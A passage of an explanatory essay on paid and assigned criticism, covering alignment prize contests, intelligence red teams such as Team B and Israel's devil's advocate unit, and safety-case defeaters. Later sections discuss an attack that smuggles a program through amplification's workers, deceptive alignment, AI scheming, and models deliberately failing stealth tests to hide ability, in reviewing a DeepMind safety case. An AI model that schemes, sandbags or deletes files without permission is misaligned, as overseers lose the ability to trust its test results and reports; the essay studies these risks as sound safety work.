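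A quick failure story was unlikely to win a prize. Christiano was most excited about critics who would "play both sides" by raising a problem, trying the plausible responses and showing that the natural repairs kept failing. Critics could assume very strange situations. Christiano wanted the extra cost of safety, as a proportion of the unsafe system's cost, to shrink towards zero as systems grew more complex. An argument that the extra cost would stay at ten times the unsafe system's cost would qualify for a prize, and an argument that it would grow faster than the unsafe system's cost would be fatal to the proposal.

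The largest award, $5,000, went to Wei Dai for *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* and the discussion around it. Amplification splits a task into small pieces, partly so that no worker sees enough of a malicious input to be corrupted by it. The post compares splitting a task this way to dividing a translation among a team. A bilingual person draws on knowledge of whole sentences that they can't write down as rules, and a team whose members each see only a fragment loses that knowledge. A person's sense of how to help users while keeping them in control may be lost in the same way.

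Eric Langlois won $3,000 for an objection about security. Even if no single worker can be corrupted, workers who pass notes can together carry out any computation, much as the simple parts of a computer do. An attacker could therefore submit a program as input, and the team might run it without any member noticing. Hackers attack ordinary software in a similar way, by stringing together harmless fragments of its own code. William Saunders added that limiting what each worker sees may also make it harder for the team to detect such an attack. The objection is close to Yudkowsky's complaint about good people running a program that none of them understands. Langlois only suspected that any useful team would have this weakness, and Christiano called the argument an intuition pump.

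The remaining $2,000 went to Saunders for a clear account of a design constraint, which Christiano classed as clarification rather than a new observation.

Christiano said the contest had clarified his thinking and shown him where to explain his research better, but he didn't announce any change to the scheme. When Dai asked during the contest for examples of arguments that had changed his mind, he listed three older ones, including a comment by Dai that had made him lower his goals for security. None used heavy mathematics or had been prompted by a prize from him. He raised his own objection about inaccessible information two years after the contest. The $10,000 prize may have paid mostly for explanations of problems he already partly knew about, though these still have some value.

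Having the proposer as judge also made it hard for critics to know which objections were in scope. Dai repeatedly asked what amplification was supposed to compete with, and said that a precise definition of the scope would help. Christiano answered that he was trying to match a particular set of AI techniques, and that learning safely from a human translator was a separate problem. That limit is reasonable, but a critic could work on an objection for weeks before discovering that it was out of scope.

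### Paying for survivors

The ELK contest of 2022 reversed the payment rule. The Alignment Research Center supplied the objections and paid people whose proposals got past them.

| | Prize for probable problems | ELK contest |
|---|---|---|
| What earned money | Reasons to think a problem had no repair | A strategy that survived every listed counterexample |
| Who judged | The scheme's author | The authors of the counterexamples |
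| How the standard changed | It depended on Christiano's judgement throughout | It rose whenever ARC published another counterexample |

The second rule is easier to work with. Entrants know what they have to beat, and each new counterexample saves later entrants from repeating the same mistake. ARC also offered money for proposals that came with a novel counterexample, so builders had less reason to hide flaws in their own work. But a list of objections encourages people to design around it, and a strategy that avoids all of them may still have an obvious flaw that nobody has written down.

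ARC paid out $274,000, about 27 times as much as Christiano had. According to Karnofsky, ARC's contest existed mostly to find people it might hire, so the larger payout doesn't show that ARC valued proposals 27 times as highly as objections. Neither contest was designed to pay people for defending someone else's proposal against a bad objection.

### Critics who got close

Dmitry Vaintrob, a mathematician, spent about three months on a work trial at ARC and left unconvinced by its basic plan. ARC wanted one formal language for both logical proofs and the rough statistical estimates that mathematicians make about primes. Vaintrob thought the two had nothing deep in common, and that ARC's very smart researchers had talked themselves into believing otherwise. Vaintrob publicly withdrew that objection in 2025.

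The missing piece was the "no-coincidence principle", roughly the idea that if a program does something a random function would almost never do, its code contains a reason. Suppose a program takes in ten bits, puts out five, and never puts out 00000. A random function avoids 00000 on any one input with probability 31/32, so the chance that it does so on all 1,024 inputs is

(31/32)¹⁰²⁴ ≈ 8 × 10⁻¹⁵

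One possible reason is that the code always sets the last bit to 1, which amounts to a short proof. Another is that the last bit depends on only three of the input bits. There are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules for three bits, and one of them always gives 1, so the program's behaviour is unusual but no longer astonishing. A complete account of such reasons needs both proofs and estimates, a combination Vaintrob had thought was confused.

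People at ARC had mentioned the principle during the work trial, but it made sense to Vaintrob only after talking with the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson. Vaintrob attributed this partly to a shared academic language and partly to respect for Aaronson, and was embarrassed by the second reason. Who makes an argument can evidently affect how a critic receives it, even when the critic is trying hard to be fair. Vaintrob kept some of the criticism, including doubts that ARC's approach could overcome known limits in logic and cryptography, and still didn't think ARC's results were exciting enough to show that the field was productive.

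Vaintrob wrote that ARC had received the criticism amazingly well and that a habit of attacking people's theoretical agendas hadn't prevented further jobs or conference visits. Matolcsi's colleagues at ARC also accepted some of his objections. But both critics had worked at ARC and had its attention. People who lost a job offer over their criticism, or never got an answer, have less reason to write about it, so published accounts probably make the field look more welcoming than it is.

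Outsiders in 2018 had a harder time. Christiano warned that he probably wouldn't have time to engage significantly with most objections. Armstrong submitted a four-part critique of amplification that won no prize, and Dai pointed out that it had missed a key part of the idea. Armstrong then wrote *The limits of corrigibility* to address that part. Even Dai had to add a note to the winning post explaining that it used "corrigibility" differently from Christiano. It seems normal for critics to misunderstand a scheme that exists mostly in its author's head and in scattered blog posts.

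### More papers than readers

One entrant in the 2018 contest said that even a keyword, or a link with the note "you misunderstood everything", would be enough feedback. Christiano replied with several paragraphs, then apologised in case he had misunderstood, because he hadn't read the comment in depth. Other replies corrected basic misunderstandings, such as the idea that his scheme infers people's values by watching their behaviour. Dai hoped that enough people would learn the ideas to continue the discussion without Christiano always being there.

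AI tools make this shortage worse. Suppose an expert needs five hours to assess a proposal and an AI can write one in five minutes (both figures are invented). In 40 minutes, one person could then generate eight proposals, enough to fill the expert's 40-hour week.

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has already changed its rules because it expected a surge in submissions. In *Explaining the New Policies*, its organisers say that AI lets people solve important open problems without understanding the problem or why anyone studies it. The conference received about 800 papers in each of the previous two years and expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, or many more without new rules. It therefore limited each author to five papers, put authors' names on submissions and made the papers public.

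Authors also have to record a talk of 20 to 30 minutes. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers don't have to watch it, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits. This lets a tired reviewer reject a paper with little effort. Computational Complexity's *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026) welcomed the extra friction but worried that judging papers by their videos would hurt non-native English speakers, and that the five-paper limit might hurt students with a busy adviser.

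STOC's public list shows 1,665 submissions, above the expected range. If three members of the 99-person committee read each paper, each member would read about 50. The limits may still have kept out hundreds of papers, but we can't tell from the total. Decisions are due in February 2027, so it is too early to judge whether the videos help.

A computer can check a mathematical proof even when few people understand it. When OpenAI released 372 mathematical results in October 2026, Aaronson (2026) reported in *The Mathocalypse* that almost no human had yet understood any of the proofs. A computer had checked one of them, a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, although the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz found the paper impossible to read without AI help. A reviewer of an alignment scheme has no such check. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* suggests first automating the research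 that people can check with experiments or formal methods, then using it to help with conceptual work. A reviewer short of time could likewise put the most checkable submissions first, but would then neglect the informal proposals the builder-breaker method was made for.

### What else people have tried

Prizes can attract work, but they don't reliably keep attracting it. The AI Alignment Prize, which ran from 2017 to 2019, drew 40, 37, 12 and 10 entries in successive rounds. LessWrong, a forum where much alignment research appears, lists a lack of prestige and the demands on organisers' time as bottlenecks. One observer noticed that none of the first 16 awards seemed to have gone to anyone with a full-time project outside alignment. Prizes pay after the work is done, so they do little to help people who can't take a month off to do it.

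Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, offered much larger prizes in 2023 for essays bearing on its own views. It gave $50,000 to an essay arguing that evolution provides no evidence for Soares's expectation that an AI's abilities will suddenly outrun its good behaviour. It gave $37,500 to another arguing that deceptive alignment, in which a model only pretends to share its developers' aims, is less than 1% likely by default. These awards show that the funder was willing to reward disagreement. But a commenter complained that outsiders couldn't tell which points had persuaded the judges, and therefore expected most of the effort to be wasted. Christiano's much smaller prize gave entrants better feedback because he included a short reason for each award.

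Organised peer review takes more time per paper but can improve the objections. *Highlights and Prizes from the 2021 Review Phase* describes a review by Adam Shimi and two colleagues of a thought experiment about AI with vastly more computing power. One reviewer suspected that an imagined game-playing system would need hand-designed rewards for every game. The reviewers looked up the real system that the imagined one was modelled on and found that it had learned its rewards from recordings of human play, which answered at least part of the objection before the author had to.

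Universities could also change what they give credit for. *How Will We Judge?* (Fortnow, 2026) points to a statement in which theory faculty ask hiring committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, and to test more thoroughly whether the candidate understands them. This would reduce the reward for producing many papers. Fortnow is less confident about relying on authors to disclose how they used AI, because they will write their disclosures carefully, and perhaps misleadingly, once committees judge them on that basis.

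## What have red teams and devil's advocates achieved in intelligence work?

Intelligence agencies were paying people to disagree long before alignment researchers offered prizes for criticism. They have used three main methods. Suppose analysts see a neighbouring army moving tanks towards the border and conclude that it is holding an exercise. A red team works out how the neighbour would attack, reasoning from the neighbour's side. A devil's advocate argues that the exercise is a cover for an invasion, whether or not they believe it. In competitive analysis, a second team studies the same photographs and intercepted messages and reaches its own conclusion.

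Christiano's breaker does parts of the first two jobs, imagining what a hostile system would do and objecting to whatever the builder proposes. But a breaker only has to show that a failure is possible, while governments usually want to know how likely an attack is.

### A post that managers didn't want

On 6 October 1973, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel. In a bulletin dated the same day, CIA analysts had written that an attack made little sense for Egypt and would be suicidal for Syria's president. William Colby, who had become director of central intelligence a month earlier, concluded that the agencies had misinterpreted what they knew, and wanted an automatic challenge to any consensus.

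The term "devil's advocate" comes from the Catholic Church, where Pope Sixtus V created the post in the late sixteenth century to document every argument against a candidate for sainthood. *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War* (Marchio, 2023) reports that in January 1974 General Daniel Graham, one of Colby's deputies, had a member of his staff play devil's advocate at a meeting of China analysts. Graham liked the result and asked how to make the role permanent.

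Most of the senior managers Colby's staff then interviewed opposed it. Some thought that a person playing a role drifts towards extreme positions because everyone knows it is an act. One asked what policymakers could do, except worry, about an objection that nobody had grounds to believe. The staff also noticed that managers most readily accepted the versions least likely to change anything. The agencies never created the post, though Marchio thinks the attempt encouraged later ones, such as the Red Cell that the CIA director set up after the September 2001 attacks.

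### How Team B was chosen

By the summer of 1976, Graham had retired from the army and joined a much more aggressive challenge to the CIA. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outsiders who advised the White House, had started it. Board members thought the National Intelligence Estimates, in which the CIA and other agencies gave their joint view of Soviet forces, had been too reassuring. In August 1975 they asked President Ford to authorise a competing analysis. Colby successfully resisted the request, but his successor, George Bush, agreed to it in 1976.

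According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978), board members also actively helped choose the people who would do the work. One of the three B teams studied Soviet defences against low-flying aircraft, another the accuracy of Soviet missiles, and the third Soviet strategy and objectives.

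Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led the third panel, the one people usually call Team B. The CIA memo *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976) records that Pipes was still recruiting in August and hoped to add Paul Nitze, a former official and prominent critic of arms-control policy. Nitze joined as an adviser, as did Paul Wolfowitz. Everyone on the panel already took a pessimistic view of Soviet intentions.

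All three teams had access to the same secret data as the government's analysts, who became the "A team". The two sides worked mostly apart, then met three times to argue over the B teams' drafts. The Senate committee found that the technical panels and the analysts had a constructive exchange. One official called the discussion of Soviet objectives "an absolute disaster for the CIA". It went badly partly because the agencies sent fairly junior specialists to face famous and articulate opponents.

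### What the panel claimed

Pipes's panel argued that the analysts had relied too much on technical data and had wrongly assumed that Soviet leaders, like Americans, saw nuclear weapons as a way to deter an attack. The panel believed that the Soviet Union wanted superiority and the ability to fight and win a nuclear war, and that the needs of its civilian economy wouldn't hold it back.

The panel's report stayed secret until 1992, when the CIA released it after Anne Cahn, a former arms-control official, went to court. In an article reprinted in the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *Evaluation of the U.S. Strategic Nuclear Triad* (1994), she compared the report with what people had since learned about Soviet forces.

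| What Team B wrote in 1976 | What Cahn found |
|---|---|
| The Soviet Union would perhaps have 600 Backfire bombers by early 1984 | It had 235 |
| Mobile equipment and existing anti-aircraft missiles could together provide a significant defence against ballistic missiles | This never happened |
| There was an intense buildup of nuclear and conventional forces of all sorts | Spending on military hardware was almost flat from 1976 to 1981 |
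| A classic Russian military text taught the "science of conquest" | A better translation is the "science of winning" |

Team B also found no evidence that the Soviet Union could detect submarines by any means other than sound, and suggested from this lack of evidence that it might already have a non-acoustic system in service. A secret system would be hard to find, but failing to find one is still weak evidence that it doesn't exist. Similarly, an audit that finds no hidden flaw in a trained model is weak evidence that the model has none.

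The CIA made large errors too. In 1976 it raised its estimate of the military's share of the Soviet economy from 6–8% to 10–15%. Its count of tanks and missiles hadn't changed, but analysts had learned that Soviet arms factories were less efficient than the agency had assumed, so the same forces were a heavier burden on the economy. This was a reason to doubt that the buildup could continue, but as Cahn points out, much of the public understood only that the Russians were spending more.

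William Perry, then deputy defence secretary, told senators in 1993 that nobody making projections in the early 1980s could have foreseen the changes Mikhail Gorbachev would bring. That is a fair defence of forecasts for the later 1980s, but not of the bomber forecast, which was already wrong by a factor of two and a half in 1984, the year before Gorbachev took power. Raymond Garthoff, a diplomat and historian who wrote a chapter of the CIA's *Watching the Bear*, concluded that virtually all of Team B's criticisms had proved wrong.

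### From a secret report to a campaign

Details leaked to the *Boston Globe* in October 1976 and appeared on the front page of the *New York Times* in December. Cahn writes that Bush, who had objected furiously to the first leak, agreed to meet the *Times* reporter himself. The Senate committee couldn't establish who leaked the material, and said the press had printed a garbled and one-sided version. It also rejected a newspaper's claim that Team B had turned the official estimate around 180 degrees.

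Team B had more influence outside the agencies. Pipes, Nitze and another panel member had leading roles in the Committee on the Present Danger, a group that campaigned for higher military spending. By 1981 Pipes was advising President Reagan on the Soviet Union, according to the Washington Monthly profile *Reagan's Dr. Strange Love* (1981). Cahn calls the Team B reports the intellectual foundation of the trillion-dollar arms buildup of the 1980s. This may give them too much credit, because Cahn also describes a broad conservative movement that was demanding a buildup before the panel first met. That movement might well have succeeded without a secret report.

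### Should a second team be balanced?

The Senate committee thought asking outsiders to review the estimates was legitimate. Its main complaint was that choosing only hardliners had decided the result in advance. It recommended that future panels represent a broad range of views and that the people who commission them supervise them more closely.

Pipes rejected the usual account of the exercise as a myth in *Team B*, a 1986 essay in the magazine *Commentary*. Two senators had already defended the panel in 1978. Daniel Patrick Moynihan argued that its job was to find out why earlier estimates had been misleading, so it made sense to pick people who disagreed with them. By the same logic, a panel in 1962 should have consisted of people who doubted the "missile gap", an earlier scare about Soviet strength. Malcolm Wallop listed a series of underestimates. The estimates had predicted that the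 Soviet Union wouldn't try to match the number of American missiles, then that it was unlikely to exceed that number by much, but it did both.

Wallop also objected that the committee had refused to judge which side was right, since nobody can assess an estimate's quality without asking whether it is accurate. The criticism of the report is strong, but it does little to help Team B, which by 1984 was failing the test Moynihan had proposed: how well each side predicted and explained events. Team B's criticisms of method have held up better than its forecasts. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) argues that some of the habits Team B criticised, such as studying each weapons programme in isolation, still distort American assessments.

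Another senator, Gary Hart, thought that one aim of the exercise was to produce a worst-case analysis. He saw value in that, but said that the official estimate should give the director's best judgement of what was likely to happen. Team B's reasoning would have suited a test of whether American forces could survive a surprise better than an estimate of what the Soviet Union would build.

### Israel's permanent sceptics

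In response to the 1973 war, Israel created a review department inside its military intelligence directorate, known as *Ipcha Mistabra* (roughly "the opposite is more likely" in Aramaic). *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms* (Kuperwasser, 2007) describes how it was meant to work. Experienced officers criticise the analysts' reports and write papers arguing for other conclusions. They also examine sudden, unexpected changes for the worse. Their memos go directly to the head of military intelligence and the main decision-makers, so the analysts they criticise can't block them.

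A 2023 book by David Sternberg, David Siman-Tov and Doron Matza describes difficulties in the department's work, according to a review in INSS's *Intelligence Supervision*. The department's reviewers often struggle to attack an assessment because analysts haven't stated it firmly enough or have mixed several claims together. If the reviewers are too confrontational, analysts stop inviting them to discussions, and the reviewers lose track of the evidence. If they cover too many subjects, analysts dismiss them as amateurs. The book recommends balancing confrontation with dialogue, and finds that the department works best when the head of military intelligence trusts the person running it.

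That dependence is awkward for a department meant to challenge the organisation. Bar (2024), in *7 October*, says the department had lost staff, its commander had a lower rank than before, and it was no longer relevant by October 2023. Attempts to set up similar bodies in Israel's other intelligence services also had little success.

Sternberg and colleagues care about whether the department makes the analysts compete and examine their assumptions, and don't think it should be judged on whether its assessments come true. This standard is fair to people whose job includes arguing for unlikely events, but it makes failure hard to show.

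### The warnings of September 2023

On 7 October 2023, Hamas led an attack from Gaza that killed about 1,200 people in Israel. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* relays a television report that the unit's head had challenged the belief that Hamas was deterred. He wrote to senior military and political decision-makers on 21 and 26 September and made the same argument in two meetings, one with the head of military intelligence.

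He predicted that Hamas would soon start a confrontation, because Israel and Saudi Arabia were moving towards normal relations and the rival Palestinian Authority was recovering. He was right about this when most of his colleagues were wrong. But the account comes from a letter he wrote in December, after the attack, and the published extracts don't mention a date or a mass invasion, so a commander who believed him might still have prepared only for rocket fire.

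Other people had more specific evidence. In 2022, Israeli intelligence had obtained Hamas's invasion plan, known as "Walls of Jericho". A non-commissioned officer known as V warned that Hamas might carry it out. According to IDA, a research institute that works for the US Defense Department, V wrote in an email that the plan no longer existed only on paper, and a lieutenant colonel replied, "It sounds imaginary to me." The Jerusalem Post reports that V's superior never passed the warnings to the top of military intelligence.

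V had details of the plan but couldn't reach the decision-makers. The official sceptic could, but seems to have argued from diplomacy. The department might have made a much stronger case if V's warnings had gone to it automatically.

The army removed the Gaza Division's intelligence officer in September 2026 (Swan, 2026, *IDF dismisses Gaza Division intelligence officer over October 7 failures*). He says in court files that the army is punishing him for wider failures (Ganot, 2026, *'Targeted killing'*). There were wider failures, which Milshtein (2026), in *50 years and one day*, blames on groupthink, contempt for the enemy and too much confidence in technology. Israelis had studied all three problems for decades after 1973.

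Decision-makers may also have discounted the September memos because of who wrote them. Suppose the chance of an attack in a given month is 1%. An official sceptic warns of one in 90% of the months before an attack, but also in 60% of quiet months, because that is the job. After a warning, the chance of an attack is

(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.6) ≈ 1.5%

If an ordinary analyst is equally good at spotting attacks but gives a false warning in only 5% of quiet months, the chance of an attack after a warning is about 15%. These figures are invented, but they show why a reader might discount a memo from a professional sceptic.

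### Assigned and sincere dissent

Psychologists and management researchers have tested whether appointed critics help groups decide. In *Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision Making* (1986), David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan had groups of business students work on a company's strategy. Some groups discussed the case until they agreed. In others, half the members made a recommendation and the other half criticised it, as a devil's advocate would. In a third set of groups, which used dialectical inquiry, the second half had to start from opposite assumptions and propose a different plan.

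Both kinds of conflict produced better recommendations than discussion alone, and dialectical inquiry was best at revealing good assumptions. But the groups that only discussed the problem were more satisfied with their decisions and more willing to work together again. A real organisation might abandon the better method because its members dislike it.

In a 1990 meta-analysis of earlier experiments, Charles Schwenk found that people who received an expert's advice along with a devil's advocate's criticism made better decisions than those who received only the advice. The results for dialectical inquiry were less consistent, so the advantage that Schweiger and colleagues found may not hold generally.

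In *Devil's Advocate Versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers tested whether an assigned critic is as useful as a person who really disagrees. They compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate, varying what the group knew about the advocate's own opinion. The sincere dissenter prompted more and better solutions than any of the devil's advocates.

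These results are compatible. An assigned critic is probably better than none, and a sincere one is probably better still. The advantage of sincerity supports the CIA managers' worry about artificial arguments and part of Moynihan's defence of Team B, whose members meant what they said. But the experiments measured the quality of ideas in short exercises, with no careers at stake. Sincerity didn't make Team B accurate or enable V to get the warnings past a superior.

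### Do the techniques help real analysts?

After the mistaken 2002 estimates of Iraq's weapons, American agencies trained analysts in "structured analytic techniques", step-by-step methods meant to counter bias. These include devil's advocacy, competing teams, alternative scenarios and checklists of assumptions. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce, RAND Corporation, 2016) found that no agency it examined routinely measured whether the techniques worked.

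The few earlier tests had mixed results. Structured hypothesis testing clearly improved military analysts' accuracy in one experiment but made little difference in another. In a third experiment, a method for comparing rival hypotheses reduced bias only among people who weren't intelligence professionals. Artner and colleagues also cite academic findings that a devil's advocate sometimes leaves people more confident in their original view. A group may feel it has dealt with objections just because somebody raised them.

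Artner and colleagues then reviewed 63 intelligence papers from 2013 and 2014. Eighteen visibly used a structured technique, including two that confined it to a box or an appendix. Most of the eighteen used scenarios. Only one used opposing teams, and none openly used a devil's advocate. Papers with structured techniques covered a wider range of outcomes, while the others mostly assumed that current trends would continue.

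That difference is partly automatic, because a paper built on alternative scenarios has to discuss more than one outcome. The review didn't check whether the papers' judgements were accurate, and its authors called it a pilot. Many analysts told them the techniques took too long, but supporters replied that using the techniques early saves time on editing and on getting other offices to agree.

### Making someone answer

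Team B could force a reply because powerful people wanted one, and it met the official analysts face to face. Israel's review department could send a memo to every important official, but no one who disagreed had to explain why. The CIA managers had seen this difficulty in 1974, when they asked what a reader was supposed to do with an objection.

One possible answer is to require people who hold the favoured view to name the evidence that would change their minds. Artner and colleagues wanted something similar from the two-team paper, which gave both arguments but no signs that would show which outcome was becoming more likely. If Israeli analysts had listed in September 2023 what they would expect to see from an undeterred Hamas, a rehearsal of the captured plan would have been an obvious entry. Someone would then have had a reason to ask for reports like V's. Safety engineers use written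 records of doubts for much the same purpose.

Such a rule would take up analysts' time, and a department that must always object could overwhelm them with memos. Artner and colleagues suggest using devil's advocates or competing teams to challenge judgements in which the agencies have high confidence. The belief that Hamas was deterred would have qualified for such a challenge.

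## How does safety engineering record and answer objections?

In industries such as aviation, rail and nuclear power, companies make a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Critics can record each objection as a defeater, which is a reason to doubt a particular claim, piece of evidence or inference in the argument. The people who want to use the system then have to answer the defeater or explain why they accept the risk, a response that Israel's official sceptics couldn't demand.

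### A tree of claims

A safety case is structured as a tree, with the main claim at the top, the smaller claims it depends on below, and the evidence at the bottom. Inferences connect the levels by explaining why the lower items, if true, are enough to establish the one above.

Suppose a developer wants to let an AI coding assistant work on customers' computers. A very small safety case might look like this:

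- **Claim:** the assistant won't delete a customer's files without permission.
- **Evidence:** it deleted nothing in 500 test sessions.
- **Inference:** an assistant that deletes nothing in 500 tests won't delete anything in use.

A critic can attack any of these lines.

| Kind of defeater | What it says | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim is false | A customer has already lost files to the assistant |
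| Undermining | The evidence is bad | The logging software crashed in 100 of the sessions, so nobody would know about a deletion |
| Undercutting | The inference fails | Testers ran the assistant from an account that couldn't delete files |

The crashed logs and the restricted account leave open whether the assistant is safe. The developer can answer both objections by repeating the sessions with working logs and full permissions. If a customer has already lost files, more tests won't answer that objection, and the developer has to change the assistant or narrow the safety claim.

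The ELK report's human simulator is an undercutting defeater too, because it undermines the inference from good training results to honesty. It also rebuts the builder's stronger claim that the training scheme works in every plausible case.

### Counting the doubts removed

Engineers had no agreed way to say how much confidence a safety case deserves. In *Eliminative Induction*, Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein proposed judging that confidence by the doubts engineers have eliminated. They write the result as i|n, or "i out of n", where n is the number of doubts listed and i is the number eliminated. The coding assistant starts at 0|3 and reaches 2|3 once the developer repeats the tests properly.

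The method later became known as eliminative argumentation. *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* (Goodenough, 2015) defines confidence as the "absence of doubt". On this view, another 500 sessions from the restricted account would add no confidence, because they would not remove any doubts.

BlackBerry QNX makes operating systems for cars and other machines. Its paper *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* describes asking the engineer preparing a case to record every doubt and argue that the system is unsafe. People tend to notice evidence for whatever they are arguing, so this assignment makes the engineer more likely to notice safety problems.

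A score of 9|10 means that engineers have removed nine of the ten doubts they identified. This isn't the same as 90% confidence, because the score doesn't depend on how likely the remaining doubt is to be right. Two safety cases can both score 9|10 even if the remaining doubt has a 0.1% chance of being right in one and a 30% chance in the other. Engineers can also raise the score without learning anything. If they have removed one doubt out of two, and then rewrite the one they removed as nine narrower doubts, the score goes from 1|2 to 9|10.

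The score also leaves out doubts that nobody has thought of. If there are 30 serious doubts and the list contains ten, a score of 9|10 means that 21 are unanswered. Two critics who work separately can roughly estimate how many doubts are missing from their lists, with the method biologists use to estimate how many fish are in a lake. Suppose one critic lists ten doubts, the other lists eight, and four are on both lists. The second critic found 40% of the first one's doubts. If that critic also found 40% of all the doubts, the total is 8 / 0.4 = 20. The two critics have 14 between them, so about six are missing. The true number is probably higher, because both critics will tend to notice the same obvious problems.

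### Doubts that could change the conclusion

Assurance 2.0, a method developed by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, sets a stricter goal than a high count of resolved doubts. The goal is indefeasible confidence, which means that no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024). To assess this, they examine whether the logic is sound, how probable the claims are, how well the case withstands counterarguments, and what risks remain. One serious doubt is enough to block a case with a score of 99|100. A doubt can stay open only if someone has assessed and accepted its risk.

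This is close to Christiano's worst-case standard, though that standard doesn't allow accepting a small risk. In practice, assessors can report only that they can't imagine any new information that would change their minds, and a breaker who has run out of objections has the same limitation.

*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0* (2024) explains how critics and developers can expand a defeater into a small case of its own, with evidence that confirms or refutes it. If the developer repeats the file-deletion tests with full permissions, a critic might reply that the assistant could recognise the test files as fake. That reply is a defeater of the developer's answer, and the developer can attack it in turn. The whole exchange stays on record for later assessors. The paper contrasts Assurance 2.0 with eliminative argumentation, which supports the main claim only by refuting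 reasons why the claim might be false. Assurance 2.0 also builds a positive argument, though its tools can handle either approach.

### A trial on Google DeepMind's safety case

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. The core of the argument has two premises:

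severe harm → (S and A)

not S, or not A

Here S is stealth at the level of the most capable humans, and A is basic situational awareness, roughly a model's knowledge of what it is and where it is running. If causing severe harm requires both abilities and the model lacks at least one, it can't cause severe harm. The logic is valid, so a critic has to attack the premises or the evidence for them. DeepMind supported the second premise with the model's poor results on tests of both abilities.

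Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues used Assurance 2.0 to review this argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). Six people each worked on the review about one day a week for three months. Bloomfield was one of them, so the review shows what the method can do with expert help and is not an independent test of it.

Each reviewer first read the safety case alone and wrote down doubts. Two of them then divided the tree between them, examined every element, and criticised each other's findings. They labelled each defeater with the number of the claim it attacked, so D1.1-1 is the first defeater of claim 1.1. A few examples, in simplified form:

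| Label | Doubt | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|
| D1-1 | The main claim covers all severe harm, but the argument covers only scheming | Narrow the claim or argue for the rest of it |
| D1.1-1 | A model without situational awareness could still do harm if its prompt contained the information it needed | Show that the model lacks both abilities |
| D1.1.1.2-1 | DeepMind assumes that human oversight works and gives no operational evidence | Test reviewers and monitors in realistic conditions |
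| D1.2.1.1-2 | The stealth tests mostly cover the model alone, without the tools and software it would use at work | Test the whole system or narrow the claim |

DeepMind had already raised about half of the 20 or so defeaters on the final list. It had said that its case would still hold in the near future, but it hadn't estimated the remaining risks or explained why they were acceptable, so those doubts were still open under Assurance 2.0.

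The reviewers set out to show that the system was unsafe to deploy. Critics with that assignment may exaggerate, as Team B did, but here a reader can compare each objection with the claim it attacks. The reviewers also judged the paper by the standard for a deployment decision, although they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the paper to make such a decision or had meant it only as research.

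### Two accidents as counterexamples

The premise that severe harm requires exceptional stealth depends on the claim that people under ordinary oversight can't cause such harm. DeepMind described its support for this claim as threat modelling and examples, but Barrett and colleagues found only a short paragraph, in which DeepMind said that oversight had historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over the company.

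The reviewers chose two accidents as counterexamples. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. In both accidents, someone had access to a powerful system and the ordinary checks failed, without covert behaviour.

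A breaker usually has to argue that a counterexample is plausible, but the Knight Capital and CrowdStrike failures actually happened. People can still dispute what they prove. Knight Capital's loss was less than half of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe financial harm, so only CrowdStrike clearly counts. DeepMind could also reply that its argument was about deliberate sabotage, not mistakes. That reply would defend only a narrower claim than the one at the top of its tree. It also isn't fully convincing, because a saboteur could submit the same faulty update and pass the same checks, at least if they didn't mind being caught afterwards.

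### Missing definitions and a wasted step

DeepMind's paper didn't define severe harm, so the reviewers had to supply their own threshold. DeepMind had said in another paper that society should decide which harms are severe. That may be right in principle, but leaving the term undefined lets a developer exclude an awkward event afterwards, much as Lakatos's pupil Delta excluded awkward solids. The case also didn't precisely define the two abilities on which its whole argument depended.

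The claim was also unclear about which system it covered. "Internal deployment" could mean use within Google DeepMind or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. The reviewers drew their own model of the deployed system, with eleven components, including memory, tools, monitors and human reviewers. According to the reviewers, DeepMind's tests covered only one of these, the language model.

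One step produced little of direct use. Two reviewers applied confirmation theory, which judges a piece of evidence E for a claim C by comparing how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false:

P(E | C) / P(E | not C)

Suppose C is the claim that a model can't act stealthily, and E is the model's failure on a stealth test. An incapable model would fail 95% of the time. If a capable model would fail only 10% of the time, the ratio is 9.5, so E strongly supports C. But if capable models often fail on purpose, raising their failure rate to 60%, the ratio is only about 1.6. These figures are invented, and the reviewers had no good way to choose real ones. The result depends on how often a capable model would hide its ability, which the two sides disagree about.

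Barrett and colleagues therefore reported verbal grades. They judged that the tests gave moderate support to narrow claims about the tasks DeepMind had designed, and weak support to claims about what the model could do in real use. The two reviewers said the process made them examine the evidence from different angles, but that its outputs were "not directly useful".

The team also wrote three counter-cases, which are arguments against relying on the safety case, each with its own claims and evidence. In one, they argued that testing a product isn't enough without also checking the organisation that builds and supervises it, as regulators do in aviation and nuclear power. Writing a counter-case resembles Christiano's attempt to merge separate failure stories into one. A developer who answers each small doubt separately may still have no answer to the combined argument.

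### METR's reviews at Anthropic

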